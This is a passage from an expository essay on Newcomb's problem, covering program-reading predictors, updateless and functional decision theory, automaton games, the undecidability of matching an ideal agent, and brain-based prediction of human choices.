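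| Takes both | Takes one box | $0 |

Lookahead compares the two choices after it knows the forecast, so it ends up in the second row. An updateless agent compares the four payoffs and chooses the first row, so it gets the million even from a weak predictor. In the third row, the predictor can find a proof for the same reason that two Provers cooperate, but the proof is longer.

The agent in the first row may still run the predictor, as long as it ignores the result. A predictor that reasons about code can easily verify the program "run the predictor, ignore its answer, take one box". But if the predictor instead runs the agent up to a deadline, it will never reach the last step, so the agent has to choose before its simulation of the predictor finishes.

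Updateless decision theory in its original form doesn't automatically produce this result. An agent following it doesn't revise its strategy based on what it observes, but can use any mathematical fact it can work out. The forecast is such a fact, because it is the output of a known program on a known input. An agent with enough computing power will therefore work out the forecast while it is still comparing strategies, and will conclude that taking both boxes is worth more. To avoid this, the agent has to be updateless about some mathematical facts as well. It can't ignore all of them, since it needs mathematics to compare the payoffs and judge whether the predictor is reliable.

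It is also unclear what the agent should suppose when it considers a choice it won't make. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks what would happen if the agent's decision procedure returned a different answer. If the procedure is deterministic, that supposition is mathematically false. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute probabilities under it. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that makes a certain choice in this problem, which is an ordinary possibility. Lookahead could then reason that if it were the kind of agent that one-boxes, the predictor would have read a different program, so the forecast Lookahead computed for its actual program would not apply.

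### The advantage of being easy to predict

A predictor that fills the box only when it can prove one-boxing gives agents a reason to be easy to predict. Suppose it finds a proof for a share v of one-boxers. A one-boxer then expects v × $1,000,000, while a two-boxer always gets $1,000 because the predictor never proves anything false. One-boxing is therefore worth more when v exceeds 0.001. This agrees with the rule that one-boxing is worth more when the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to more than 1.001, since the accuracy for two-boxers is 1.

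If a program is certain to pass the proof search, adding a feature that lowers v to 0.99 costs its author an expected $10,000, ten times what the transparent box contains. The author should therefore leave the feature out unless it is worth more than $10,000 elsewhere.

The incentive depends on what the predictor does when it fails to find a proof. If it fills the box unless it can prove that the program two-boxes, a program that takes both boxes in a way too obscure for the predictor to prove gets $1,001,000. Programmers would then try to make their programs hard to understand.

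Weak predictors with good access to an agent's code may be fairly common. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an artificial agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know how it works and can predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate. In the paper's version, each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other side gets 0. If the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, the agent expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. The agent could gain by being easy to predict even if it computes far faster than the programmers do.

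Being predictable can also cost an agent money. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a researcher who can predict a wealthy trading agent has developed a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the researcher releases it, the agent can prevent the damage only by paying $100 million. Causal decision theory advises the agent to pay, since that is cheaper than the damage. But the researcher is cautious and releases the virus only when quite sure that the agent will pay. The researcher therefore demands money from an agent that predictably pays, but not from one that predictably refuses or is too complicated to predict.

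### Oracles and logical induction

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, removes the limits on proof length. One side has an oracle for what ZFC can prove. The other side has a stronger oracle for a system with weaker axioms. The system is Peano arithmetic plus every true statement of the form "for every number n, such-and-such holds", where a finite calculation can check each case. "Program P never stops" is a statement of this kind because it means P is still running after n steps, for every n.

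The results are the same as before. When the agent has the stronger axioms and the predictor has the stronger oracle, the agent proves that the predictor is reliable and takes one box. When the agent has the stronger oracle and the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The oracles simplify the proofs, but they don't help the agent in Drescher's problem, where the agent has more computing power than the predictor.

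To win, a proof-searching agent must choose early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning, but late enough to have proved that the predictor makes no mistakes. No length of search seems likely to meet both conditions, because of the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

Logical induction makes the second condition easier to meet. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities with further computation. An agent that uses it can learn from similar cases that the predictor is usually right, without proving that it always is. Suppose the predictor was right in 990 of 1,000 earlier cases, and the agent needs 10,000 steps to review them and a billion steps to compute the new forecast. If it chooses after 10,000 steps, it estimates R at 0.99, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.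 If it finishes computing the forecast before choosing, it takes both boxes.

The agent shouldn't always stop after 10,000 steps, because in other problems more thinking helps. If someone offers a prize for the answer to a long sum, the agent should finish the sum. One proposal is that the agent use the early stage to choose a strategy for the later one, such as "take one box whatever the simulation shows, but report the sum when it is finished". An agent with this strategy gets both prizes, but it still needs a rule for when to end the early stage. If that stage is too short, the agent will choose a strategy on poor information, and if it is too long, the agent will already have computed the forecast. Nobody has found a general rule that avoids both errors.

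The later stage must also carry out the strategy after learning that taking both boxes would bring in another $1,000. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless decision theory. Earlier research on this question used agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard, and it ran into difficulties with Löb's theorem. The agents in *Understanding Trust* maximize expected utility instead.

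Vanessa Kosoy made a stronger claim on the podcast AXRP (2021), saying that infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that she helped to develop, "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. The theory is for agents whose hypotheses don't include an exact description of the world. Kosoy explains that an agent has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, which is therefore too big to appear in any of them. An agent that simulates its predictor is in this position. It may have an exact model of the predictor, but it can't have one of its own program, which the predictor is reading.

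### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists can accept every step of Lookahead's reasoning. Their usual argument for taking both boxes is especially persuasive here, because Lookahead knows that the opaque box is empty and that it would get nothing by taking only that box.

On this view, the $999,000 was never available to Lookahead, because the predictor had already decided to reward a different kind of agent. Lookahead therefore didn't lose the money by choosing badly. Suppose a predictor gave $1,000,000 to everyone who chooses whichever option comes first in the alphabet. People who choose alphabetically would get rich, but that wouldn't make choosing alphabetically rational. Soares and Fallenstein note that many decision theorists similarly hold that it is rational to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, even against a perfect copy of oneself.

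The comparison with the alphabet fits this problem better than the standard one. A perfect predictor pays every one-boxer the same, however the agent arrives at its choice. A weak predictor pays the agent Always $1,000,000 and pays nothing to a one-boxer whose reasoning is too long for it to follow, so it rewards something other than the choice. But a program's code determines its running time just as it determines its choice, and the program's author can take both into account.

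As in the prisoner's dilemma between programs, even a programmer who follows causal decision theory should submit the program that earns the reward, in this case Always. Likewise, a causal decision theorist that can rewrite its own code should turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor reads it. Once the predictor has read the code and filled the box, the agent should change back, because taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more. But a predictor that foresees the second change will leave the box empty, so the first change helps only if the agent makes it permanent.

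### Repeated games against a simpler player

A simple player can sometimes profit from an opponent's ability to predict it. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. One player is a program that always writes $9. An opponent that can read the program will see that $1 is the most it can get, so it writes $1. Like Lookahead, the opponent treats the other side's behaviour as fixed and chooses the best response to it.

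The opponent could refuse on principle to accept less than $5. A program that foresaw this would do best to write $5. But if both sides commit to $9 without considering what the other will do, they both get nothing. Being updateless doesn't determine which side should give way.

In *Bounded versus unbounded rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied repeated two-player games in which one player can use only connected finite automata and the other can use any strategy. A finite automaton's current state determines its move, and the opponent's move determines its next state. The automaton is connected if the opponent can bring it from any state to any other by some series of moves. This excludes an automaton that responds to one defection by defecting forever.

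Gilboa and Samet prove that the unrestricted player has a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as any other against every automaton the first player might choose. Roughly, he can experiment until he knows how the automaton behaves, then repeat whatever series of moves gives him the highest average payoff. Because the automaton is connected, he can undo the effects of any experiment, and losses from experimenting don't affect his long-run average. But this strategy makes him predictable. The first player can choose an automaton against which the unrestricted player's best series of moves is also very good for the first player. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail".

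For example, let the game be the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, where mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0. The first player chooses this automaton, which starts in state 1:

| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects | 2 | 1 |
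| 2 | Cooperates | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defects | 1 | 3 |

If the opponent always cooperates, he alternates between getting 0 and 3, an average of 1.5. If he defects in state 2, he gets 4 but must then cooperate twice, getting 0 each time, before the automaton cooperates again, so his average is 4/3. If he always defects, he gets 1. He therefore does best by cooperating in every round. The automaton then alternates between getting 4 and 3, an average of 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

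The blackmail works only if the opponent is clever enough to give in. Suppose he can play only tit for tat. Against the blackmailing automaton, he cooperates, defects and cooperates in the first three rounds, and from the fourth round on both players defect forever and get 1 each. The first player would do better to choose an automaton that always cooperates, since each would then get 3. The opponent therefore gets more when everyone knows he can play only tit for tat than the 1.5 he would get if he could play anything.

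Unlike Newcomb's predictor, the automaton responds to moves the opponent has already made. The opponent's cooperation causes the automaton to cooperate later, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate.

The simpler player has no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet show that the unrestricted player can hold the long-run payoff of any finite automaton, connected or not, down to the amount it could guarantee itself against any opponent. He can do this by listing all finite automata and always playing against the first one on the list that fits the moves so far. The true automaton is on the list, so he changes his guess only finitely many times. After that he predicts every move correctly, and in matching pennies he wins every round.

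## Checking an agent against an ideally rational procedure

Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for taking one box. Omega could instead reward rationality by putting $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents that decide as an ideally rational agent would. Forum debaters also imagine an Omega that punishes anyone who follows a particular theory. Either way, Omega has to compare the agent with a standard.

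The comparison is easy if the agent only has to match the ideal agent's choice in this one problem. Omega predicts what the agent will choose and works out what the ideal agent would choose. If the ideal agent would take one box, the rule is the same as in the standard problem. If it would take both, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get nothing. The comparison is much harder if the agent has to match the ideal agent in every situation it could face, or has to reach its decisions in the same way.

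### Matching the ideal in every situation

Suppose a program called Ideal always finishes and returns the rational choice between two options for any problem. Number the possible problems 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent has the same strategy as Ideal if it makes the same choice as Ideal on every problem.

Rice's theorem implies that Omega can't check this for arbitrary programs, some of which never choose. But Omega can't check it even if every agent is certain to choose. To see why, take any program M, which may or may not stop, and write an agent called Sleeper. Given problem number n, Sleeper works as follows:

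1. Run M for n steps.
2. If M hasn't stopped, return the same choice as Ideal on problem n.
3. If M has stopped, return the opposite choice.

Sleeper always finishes, because it runs M for only a limited number of steps. If M never stops, Sleeper agrees with Ideal on every problem. If M stops after 5,000 steps, Sleeper agrees with Ideal on problems 1 to 4,999 and disagrees on all the others. So Sleeper has Ideal's strategy exactly when M never stops. If Omega could always tell whether an agent had Ideal's strategy, it could solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

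The proof doesn't depend on what Ideal considers rational. It works for any program that always finishes, even Always.

Omega can still detect every agent that differs from Ideal by running both programs on problem 1, then problem 2, and so on until they disagree. But if they never disagree, the search never ends, and even a million matching answers don't show that the next one will match. Omega doesn't need to search if the agent's author submits Ideal's own text or attaches a proof that the program always agrees with Ideal, since Omega can check a proof mechanically even when finding one is hard.

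Real agents can take in only a limited amount of information, so they face a finite list of problems. If each problem is described in 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 possible problems, and Omega can test the agent on all of them. At 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so Omega can test only a sample. If an agent departs from Ideal on 1 percent of problems, 500 random tests will miss every departure with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. But if the agent departs on only one problem, such as Newcomb's, sampling will almost certainly miss it.

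### Which machines can a program compare?

Simpler machines are easier to compare. Suppose that Ideal and the agent are both finite automata with 100 states. When both read the same string, they can end up in at most 10,000 pairs of states, and the current pair determines how both will respond to whatever comes next. Omega starts with the pair of initial states and lists every pair that the two automata can reach. If they give different answers in any of those pairs, their strategies differ. Otherwise they have the same strategy, even though they can read infinitely many strings.

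This method fails for pushdown automata, because a stack can grow without limit. Computer scientists had wondered since the 1960s whether a program could always tell if two deterministic pushdown automata accept the same strings. Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that a program can.

His result doesn't extend to nondeterministic pushdown automata. A nondeterministic machine may have several permitted moves at the same point, and it accepts a string if any series of permitted moves leads to acceptance. Suppose we write out the complete run of a Turing machine, from start to stop, as one string. With a suitable notation, a nondeterministic pushdown automaton can accept every string except a correct record of such a run, by guessing where the string contains an error and then checking that place. If the Turing machine never stops, there is no correct record, so the automaton accepts every string.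 Telling whether it accepts the same strings as an automaton that accepts everything would therefore solve the halting problem.

| Type of machine | Can a program always tell whether two of them give the same answers? |
|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automata | Yes, quickly |
| Nondeterministic finite automata | Yes, but all known methods take exponentially long in the worst case |
| Deterministic pushdown automata | Yes, but the known methods can take impractically long |
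| Nondeterministic pushdown automata | No, but a search will find any difference |
| Turing machines that always finish | No, but a search will find any difference |
| Turing machines in general | No, and a search can miss differences too |

For Turing machines in general, a search can miss differences because one machine may output an answer while the other is still running, and Omega can't always tell whether the other will output one later.

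### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

Omega could also require the agent to reason the same way as the ideal agent. If the ideal agent works out expected values, Calculate would pass this test and Compare would fail, even though they always make the same choices.

When the agents are programs, Omega can compare their texts, but an exact comparison rejects a program that differs only in its variable names. A looser test would have to specify which differences matter. Andreas Blass, Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich argued in 2009 that no single definition of "the same algorithm" suits every purpose.

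Brains and calculators don't come with a text that specifies their algorithm, so the philosopher William MacAskill thinks there may be no fact about which algorithm they run for Omega to find out. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows the same answers with the opposite sign, such as –4 instead of 4. If the foreign minus sign means what ours does, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, so it runs a different algorithm. But if people in that country write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill concludes that a physical process runs a particular algorithm only under an interpretation of its inputs and outputs.

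This is a problem for functional decision theory, which tells an agent to suppose that if its decision procedure returned a different answer, it would do so everywhere the procedure runs. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) treats separate implementations of one mathematical function as having the same result for logical reasons, not causal ones. MacAskill argues that if it is a matter of interpretation whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm, the theory recommends one box under one interpretation and two under another. He adds that most accounts of physical computation let a single process run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's algorithm under some interpretation, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with its choice.

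One reply from defenders of the theory, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), compares the predictor to someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 when asked for 34 + 42. Their answers match because the person and the calculator both depend on the addition function. This explanation assumes that there is a fact about which function each of them computes, which MacAskill disputes.

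Other defenders say that the foreign calculator must find the ordinary sum before attaching the wrong sign, so both calculators depend on addition. One could equally say that the ordinary calculator finds the foreign answer and removes the sign. The defenders reply that the order of the calculations doesn't matter, as long as each calculator's output determines the other's.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) develops this idea without defining sameness. It treats two functions, *f* and *g*, as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. If *a* relabels the inputs and *b* relabels the outputs, the condition is *g*(*a*(*x*)) = *b*(*f*(*x*)) for every relevant *x*. For the calculators, *a* leaves the inputs unchanged and *b* reverses the sign of the output. The agent looks for relabellings that it can test and profit from, and otherwise follows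 causal decision theory. It can ignore the US economy because nobody has found a relabelling there that it could profit from.

That may be enough for an agent deciding how to act, but it isn't enough for an Omega that rewards rationality. If Omega may relabel "one box" as "two boxes" and vice versa, then a program that always takes one box is equivalent to a program that always takes both. Omega has to fix the meaning of the outputs first. It can do this when comparing choices, because anyone can see how many boxes the agent takes. MacAskill's objection is much more serious for a test of the agent's reasoning, because the intermediate steps have no such fixed meaning.

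In the comments on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski replies that we need facts about computation anyway. For example, if suffering depends on what a brain computes, we need them to say which organisms are suffering. He agrees that a good account of computation must not imply that every physical system runs every algorithm, and he regards this requirement as one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

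MacAskill also objects that functional decision theory's advice would change abruptly. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor relies only on nationality. This predictor isn't running anyone's algorithm, so the theory seems to recommend two boxes. If we make the predictor more sophisticated in small steps, the recommendation must change to one box at some step, and MacAskill finds it implausible that such a small change could matter so much. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts the abrupt change because it happens at the step where the agent finds a relabelling it can profit from. The advice changes back to two boxes if the agent becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in the predictor's simulation, since it can then take one box in the simulation and both in reality.

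### Is there a program for the ideal?

So far Ideal has been a program that always finishes. No such program exists if ideal rationality requires knowing every mathematical truth. Suppose a bookmaker shows an ideally rational agent a program and offers a dollar for correctly saying whether the program will ever stop. The agent would always win the dollar, so anyone could solve the halting problem by watching how it bets. No program can do that, so the agent can't be a program.

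Difficulties like those with halting bets also arise in ordinary games. Vicki Knoblauch showed in 1994 that some computable strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma have no computable best reply. John Nachbar and William Zame proved a similar result in 1996 for games in which later payoffs count for less.

An opponent called Examiner shows how this can happen. Every program that someone could enter in the Newcomb contest is given a number. In round n, the player predicts what program n will do, cooperating for "one box" and defecting for "both boxes". Examiner runs the programs in the background, a few more steps each round. It cooperates until it finds a wrong prediction, then defects forever. If a program never chooses, neither prediction counts as wrong.

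With the payoffs used earlier, a player who never gave a wrong answer would get 3 or 4 in every round. But no program can give an answer for every program and be right about every one that makes a choice. So any player that is a program will eventually make a mistake that Examiner discovers, and from then on it gets at most 1 per round. Its long-run average is at most 1, even if it has read the code of Examiner, which is also a program.

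In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter asked whether an agent could learn to do as well, in every environment that a program can generate, as someone who had known the environment from the start. A deterministic agent that is a program can't, because one of those environments runs a copy of the agent and pays a dollar for whichever act the copy doesn't choose. The agent never earns anything there, but it would earn a dollar every round by doing the opposite.

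Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no agent, computable or not, can make its shortfall vanish in every such environment. An act that used to give low reward may have improved, so the agent has to keep trying it, and it loses reward whenever the act is still bad. If only the average shortfall has to vanish, some uncomputable agents succeed, depending on how much weight they give to the future.

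Soares and Fallenstein accept that nobody could run their idealized decision process. They want it to define the best decision, because they doubt that anyone who can't state that definition is ready to build methods that approximate it. Omega might be able to prove what such a process would choose in a particular problem. But to use the process as a general test, Omega would need some way to find out what it would choose.

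Functional decision theory is also incompletely defined. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that its proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of what would follow from a mathematically false supposition. MacAskill illustrates the problem with the supposition that 6,288 + 1,048 does not equal 7,336. If that sum were different, the rest of mathematics and the laws of physics would have to change too, and the agent would no longer be considering anything like Newcomb's problem. Demski agrees that the difficulty is serious, but thinks that rival theories will face it too when applied to agents that can prove what they will do. Until it is resolved, an Omega that wanted to reward followers of functional decision theory would have no complete program to compare them with.

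### Rationality within a computing limit

A less demanding view is that an agent is rational if it does as well as its computing resources allow. MacAskill distinguishes the standard for judging an act from the method a person should use to choose one. In chess, the standard is checkmate, but a player who thought only about checkmate would do badly. Players do better by following rules such as "rooks are worth more than bishops". MacAskill says he doesn't run any of the standard decision theories, because considering every possible action and state of the world would take him years.

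Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian made this idea precise in 1995. They defined the ideal as the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment, and called this bounded optimality. If programs may have only 20 bits, there are about a million of them. Omega can run each for 10,000 steps on 1,000 test problems, which takes about 10¹³ steps, or roughly three hours at a billion steps per second. At 100 bits the same search would take about 4 × 10²⁰ years, but a program could still find the ideal in principle.

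A limit also makes Examiner less of a threat. Suppose each round counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Since the payoff in any round is at most 4, everything after round 79 is worth less than 0.01 in total. There are 2⁷⁹ possible sequences of moves for the first 79 rounds, which is finite but far too many to try in practice. By trying them all against a copy of Examiner, a player could get within 0.01 of the best possible payoff.

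On this definition, Omega has to know which machine the agent runs on. Suppose someone offers a prize for the result of a calculation that takes a billion steps. An agent with time for two billion steps should do the calculation, while one with time for 10,000 should guess. Omega also has to know which problems the agent is likely to meet. A program that does best when most problems are long sums may do badly when most involve predictors.

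Several programs may tie for best, so Omega should compare scores rather than procedures. Then it doesn't need to decide whether Calculate and Compare use the same algorithm. If Omega requires identical strategies and the list of problems is infinite, it has trouble with Sleeper again, because Sleeper needs only slightly more time than Ideal.

### Problems that reward or punish a theory

Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor richly rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will be richly rewarded. On their view, Newcomb's predictor is already an Omega that punishes rational agents.

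One can easily invent a predictor that punishes any other theory. In *How can we compare decision theories?*, Omega offers two envelopes and the agent may take one. The right envelope contains $1,000. The left one contains $1 billion unless the agent uses theory A to decide, in which case it is empty. Followers of A can get at most $1,000, however good A is in other situations. To fill the envelopes, Omega has to determine which theory the agent uses, so it faces all the difficulties of deciding whether two algorithms are the same.

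The same post describes a version in which Omega needs to examine only the agent's behaviour. If theories A and B really differ, they must recommend different acts in some situation. Omega simulates the agent in that situation and puts $1,000,000 in the left envelope if the agent acts as B recommends. This takes only one simulation, but it doesn't show that the agent follows B, since many other theories may recommend the same act there.

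Some commenters answered that the follower of A loses only because it lacks information. The simulated agent doesn't know that $1,000,000 depends on its act, and if it knew, following A might lead it to act differently. One of them compared this to a simpler case, in which Omega asks whether you prefer red or blue and pays you $1,000,000 if you name its own favourite. Whether to say "red" depends on how likely you think you are to meet an Omega that likes red, and a wrong guess doesn't show that you reason badly.

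*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) applies the idea to Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor pays $1,000,000 to agents who would take both boxes in the ordinary problem. In Newcomb's Apology, it pays $1,000,000 to agents who would take one. In both cases the agent may take another $1,000 as well. If the simulated agent believes it is facing the ordinary problem, these are the results:

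| | Functional decision theory | Causal decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The post argues that such cases cancel out, since for every predictor that favours one theory we can describe another that favours its rival. But being able to describe both cases doesn't make them equally likely. If they are equally likely, each theory averages $501,000, but if Revenge is twice as common as Apology, causal decision theory averages about $668,000 and functional decision theory about $334,000.

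Schwarz similarly argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if someone were set to punish followers of functional decision theory, an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would be wise to build something else. A commenter replied that this can hardly count against functional decision theory, because no theory can protect its followers from someone who punishes them for following it. The commenter is right that every theory is equally vulnerable to such punishment, but Schwarz needs only the weaker claim that no theory earns the most in every environment.

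### Paying only for the decision

Yudkowsky responds by comparing theories only on problems where the agent's decisions determine the payoff, whatever reasoning produced them. He includes decisions the agent would make in other situations, so counterfactual mugging qualifies. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls such problems "fair". Newcomb's problem is also fair, because the predictor pays Calculate, Compare and Always the same amount for taking one box. The envelopes that punish theory A don't qualify, because the payoff depends on which theory the agent uses.

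Under this restriction, Omega needs only one row of the agent's strategy in both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. It doesn't have to compare the agent with an ideally rational one, know which theory the agent follows, or determine whether two systems run the same algorithm.

Read strictly, the restriction also excludes the predictor that fills the box only if it can prove that the agent will take one box, because two agents that both take one box can get different amounts from it.

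Critics doubt that the restriction to fair problems is neutral. Schwarz expects causal decision theorists to say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the opaque box and the agent can't change that. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly argues that the predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful act available. MacAskill thinks that success on fair problems is weak evidence for a theory until its defenders can say exactly which problems are fair. Demski concedes that the 2017 paper should have specified this, at least for a simple class of games.

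Demski's own standard is the average payoff an agent can expect before it has observed anything. MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much this choice of standard matters. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right, and taking Right costs $100. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ cases has put a bomb in Left if it foresaw that the agent would take Right. The agent sees the bomb and a note saying that the predictor foresaw Right. Functional decision theory still recommends taking Left, even though the agent would burn to death.

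MacAskill objects that an agent who knows the outcome of every option should choose the best one, which here is to pay the $100. Demski replies that an agent who always takes Left will almost never find a bomb there. Before the agent sees the boxes, Left is the better strategy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a good bet that happened to lose. They agree about what the predictor does and what each option leads to, so further computation by Omega would not settle which agent is rational.

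Fair rules can also put a particular program at a disadvantage without anyone examining the agent. In a case from the forum debates, Omega offers every agent a choice between $1 and a sealed prize. It has already simulated one particular program, called Best here, in the same situation. The prize is $100 if the simulation took the $1, and $2 if it took the prize. The simulation uses its own random numbers, so it and the real Best can choose differently. If Best takes the $1 with probability p, its expected payoff in dollars is

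p² + 100p(1 − p) + p(1 − p) + 2(1 − p)² = 2 + 97p − 98p².

This is highest when p is about 0.495, where Best expects about $26. Any other agent can take the prize, which is worth about $50.50 on average, because Omega applies the same rule to everyone and never examines the agent it faces. Best earns less because its strategy determines the prize, and it must take the $1 about half the time to keep the prize valuable.

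## Predicting a person from the brain

A human participant has no source code, so a predictor must start from his brain to follow his reasoning. In Neal's version of the problem, the predictor examines him in one room and fills the boxes before he goes to a second room to deliberate for as long as he needs.

### Why the delay matters

If the participant has made up his mind before the scan, the predictor only has to find out what he decided and whether he is likely to stick to it. If he has never thought about the problem, the predictor has to foresee what he will think of in the second room and how he will react to it. Neal points out that the choice may depend on whether the participant happens to recall an old memory, or whether his pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

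Some philosophers think the choice exists before deliberation. Wolfgang Spohn holds that deliberation merely reveals a view the participant already had, even if the participant had never considered the question. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Even if Spohn is right, the predictor must still discover that view, which may be as hard as following the deliberation that would reveal it.

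A short deadline would make prediction easier. In a 1998 paper, the philosopher Schmidt gave participants one minute to choose. Neal remarks that if Schmidt's argument depends on such a short limit, the paper refutes itself, since it clearly took more than a minute to write.

### What brain recordings have predicted

Benjamin Libet asked people to flick a finger whenever they liked while he recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. A signal called the readiness potential began as much as a second and a half before the movement, but people may have become aware of their intention to move only about half a second before it. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that Libet did not establish how often the signal appeared without a movement following, so it was unclear how well the signal could predict one.

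Peter Slezak suggested in 2013 that a Newcomb predictor could use signals of this kind, which appear 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding. Neal calls it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between prediction and choice. Such a predictor would detect the end of the participant's deliberation, but its task is to forecast the result before deliberation starts.

In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues used brain imaging to predict which of two buttons a person would press. According to Aaronson, they were right about 60 percent of the time, four or more seconds in advance. A predictor with that accuracy for both choices in Newcomb's problem would easily pass the 0.5005 threshold. But people in such experiments have no reason to prefer one button to the other, so we can learn little from the result about a choice that someone makes by weighing arguments. Predicting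 the button presses may not require a scanner either, since a simple program of Aaronson's reached about 70 percent on a similar task using only past key presses. He would like to see the two methods compared directly.

Uri Maoz and colleagues reported a more competitive experiment in 2012. Their subjects were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. After a five-second countdown, the patient and an opponent each raised a hand, and the patient won money if they had raised different hands. A computer predicted the choices of two patients in real time, half a second before the signal to move, with 68 percent accuracy. When the researchers tested an improved system on recordings from seven patients, it was right 83 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92 percent if it could skip the 30 percent of trials where it was least confident, but Newcomb's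 predictor has to fill the boxes for every participant.

These patients had money at stake and a reason to be unpredictable, so their choices resemble Newcomb's problem more than Soon's button presses do. They still had nothing to deliberate about in the half second after the prediction. A participant who works through Newcomb's problem with pencil and paper could change his mind several times.

Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested in 2016 whether people can cancel a movement after a computer has detected that it is coming. Subjects earned points by pressing a button before a stop signal appeared. A computer trained to recognise their readiness potentials triggered the stop signal when it detected one. People could cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement began, but not if it came later. A predictor that detects someone preparing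 to reach for both boxes can therefore be wrong, unless it waits until the last 200 milliseconds before the movement.

In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues used electrodes in the motor cortex of people with severe paralysis to decode words they only imagined saying, with up to 74 percent accuracy and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Such a device might detect a participant silently rehearsing "I'll take both" during the scan. It decodes words as the person thinks them, so it would not help predict thoughts he has not had yet.

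Aaronson judges such results by both their accuracy and their lead time. A prediction made a minute ahead leaves time for a deliberate choice, while one made a tenth of a second ahead concerns little more than a reflex. An accuracy of 51 percent would surprise nobody, because salespeople already exploit the fact that people are somewhat predictable.

### Why near-perfect prediction may need a simulation

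Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 0.9999. Statistics about similar people might produce a good forecast, but Neal doubts they could produce one this accurate. A detailed scan, perhaps down to the strengths of individual synapses, would describe a brain unlike any the predictor has data on. To use the scan, the predictor would therefore have to know how brains work and simulate the participant's thoughts, along with the room he is thinking in.

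Aaronson reaches the same conclusion by imagining a participant whose mind wanders. The predictor's smugness reminds the participant of Andrew, a counselor at Camp Kirkville who once scolded him for hiding candy bars. The participant counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this, the predictor must know about the camp, the counselor and the candy, and that the participant will think of them. The participant could have used any other memory. Aaronson therefore calls the problem "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could reliably predict this choice could predict anything else about the person. The term is an analogy with problems in computer science whose solution would also solve every other problem in some class.

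The idea is older than Aaronson's post. Neal (2006) says in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he had written a paper on it twenty years earlier, which the journal *Mind* rejected. He admits that some other method of accurate prediction might exist, but thinks anyone who treats the problem as a serious paradox should at least hint at what that method could be.

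### The participant may be the simulation

Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation of the participant is conscious. It has the same memories and thoughts as the original, and from its own point of view it is a person in a room with two boxes. A participant who knows how the predictor works therefore can't tell whether he is the person or the simulation.

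If he is the simulation, his choice causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box or leave it empty. Neal works out what the real participant receives in each case:

| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are the simulation, and the real participant will take one box | You are the simulation, and the real participant will take both |
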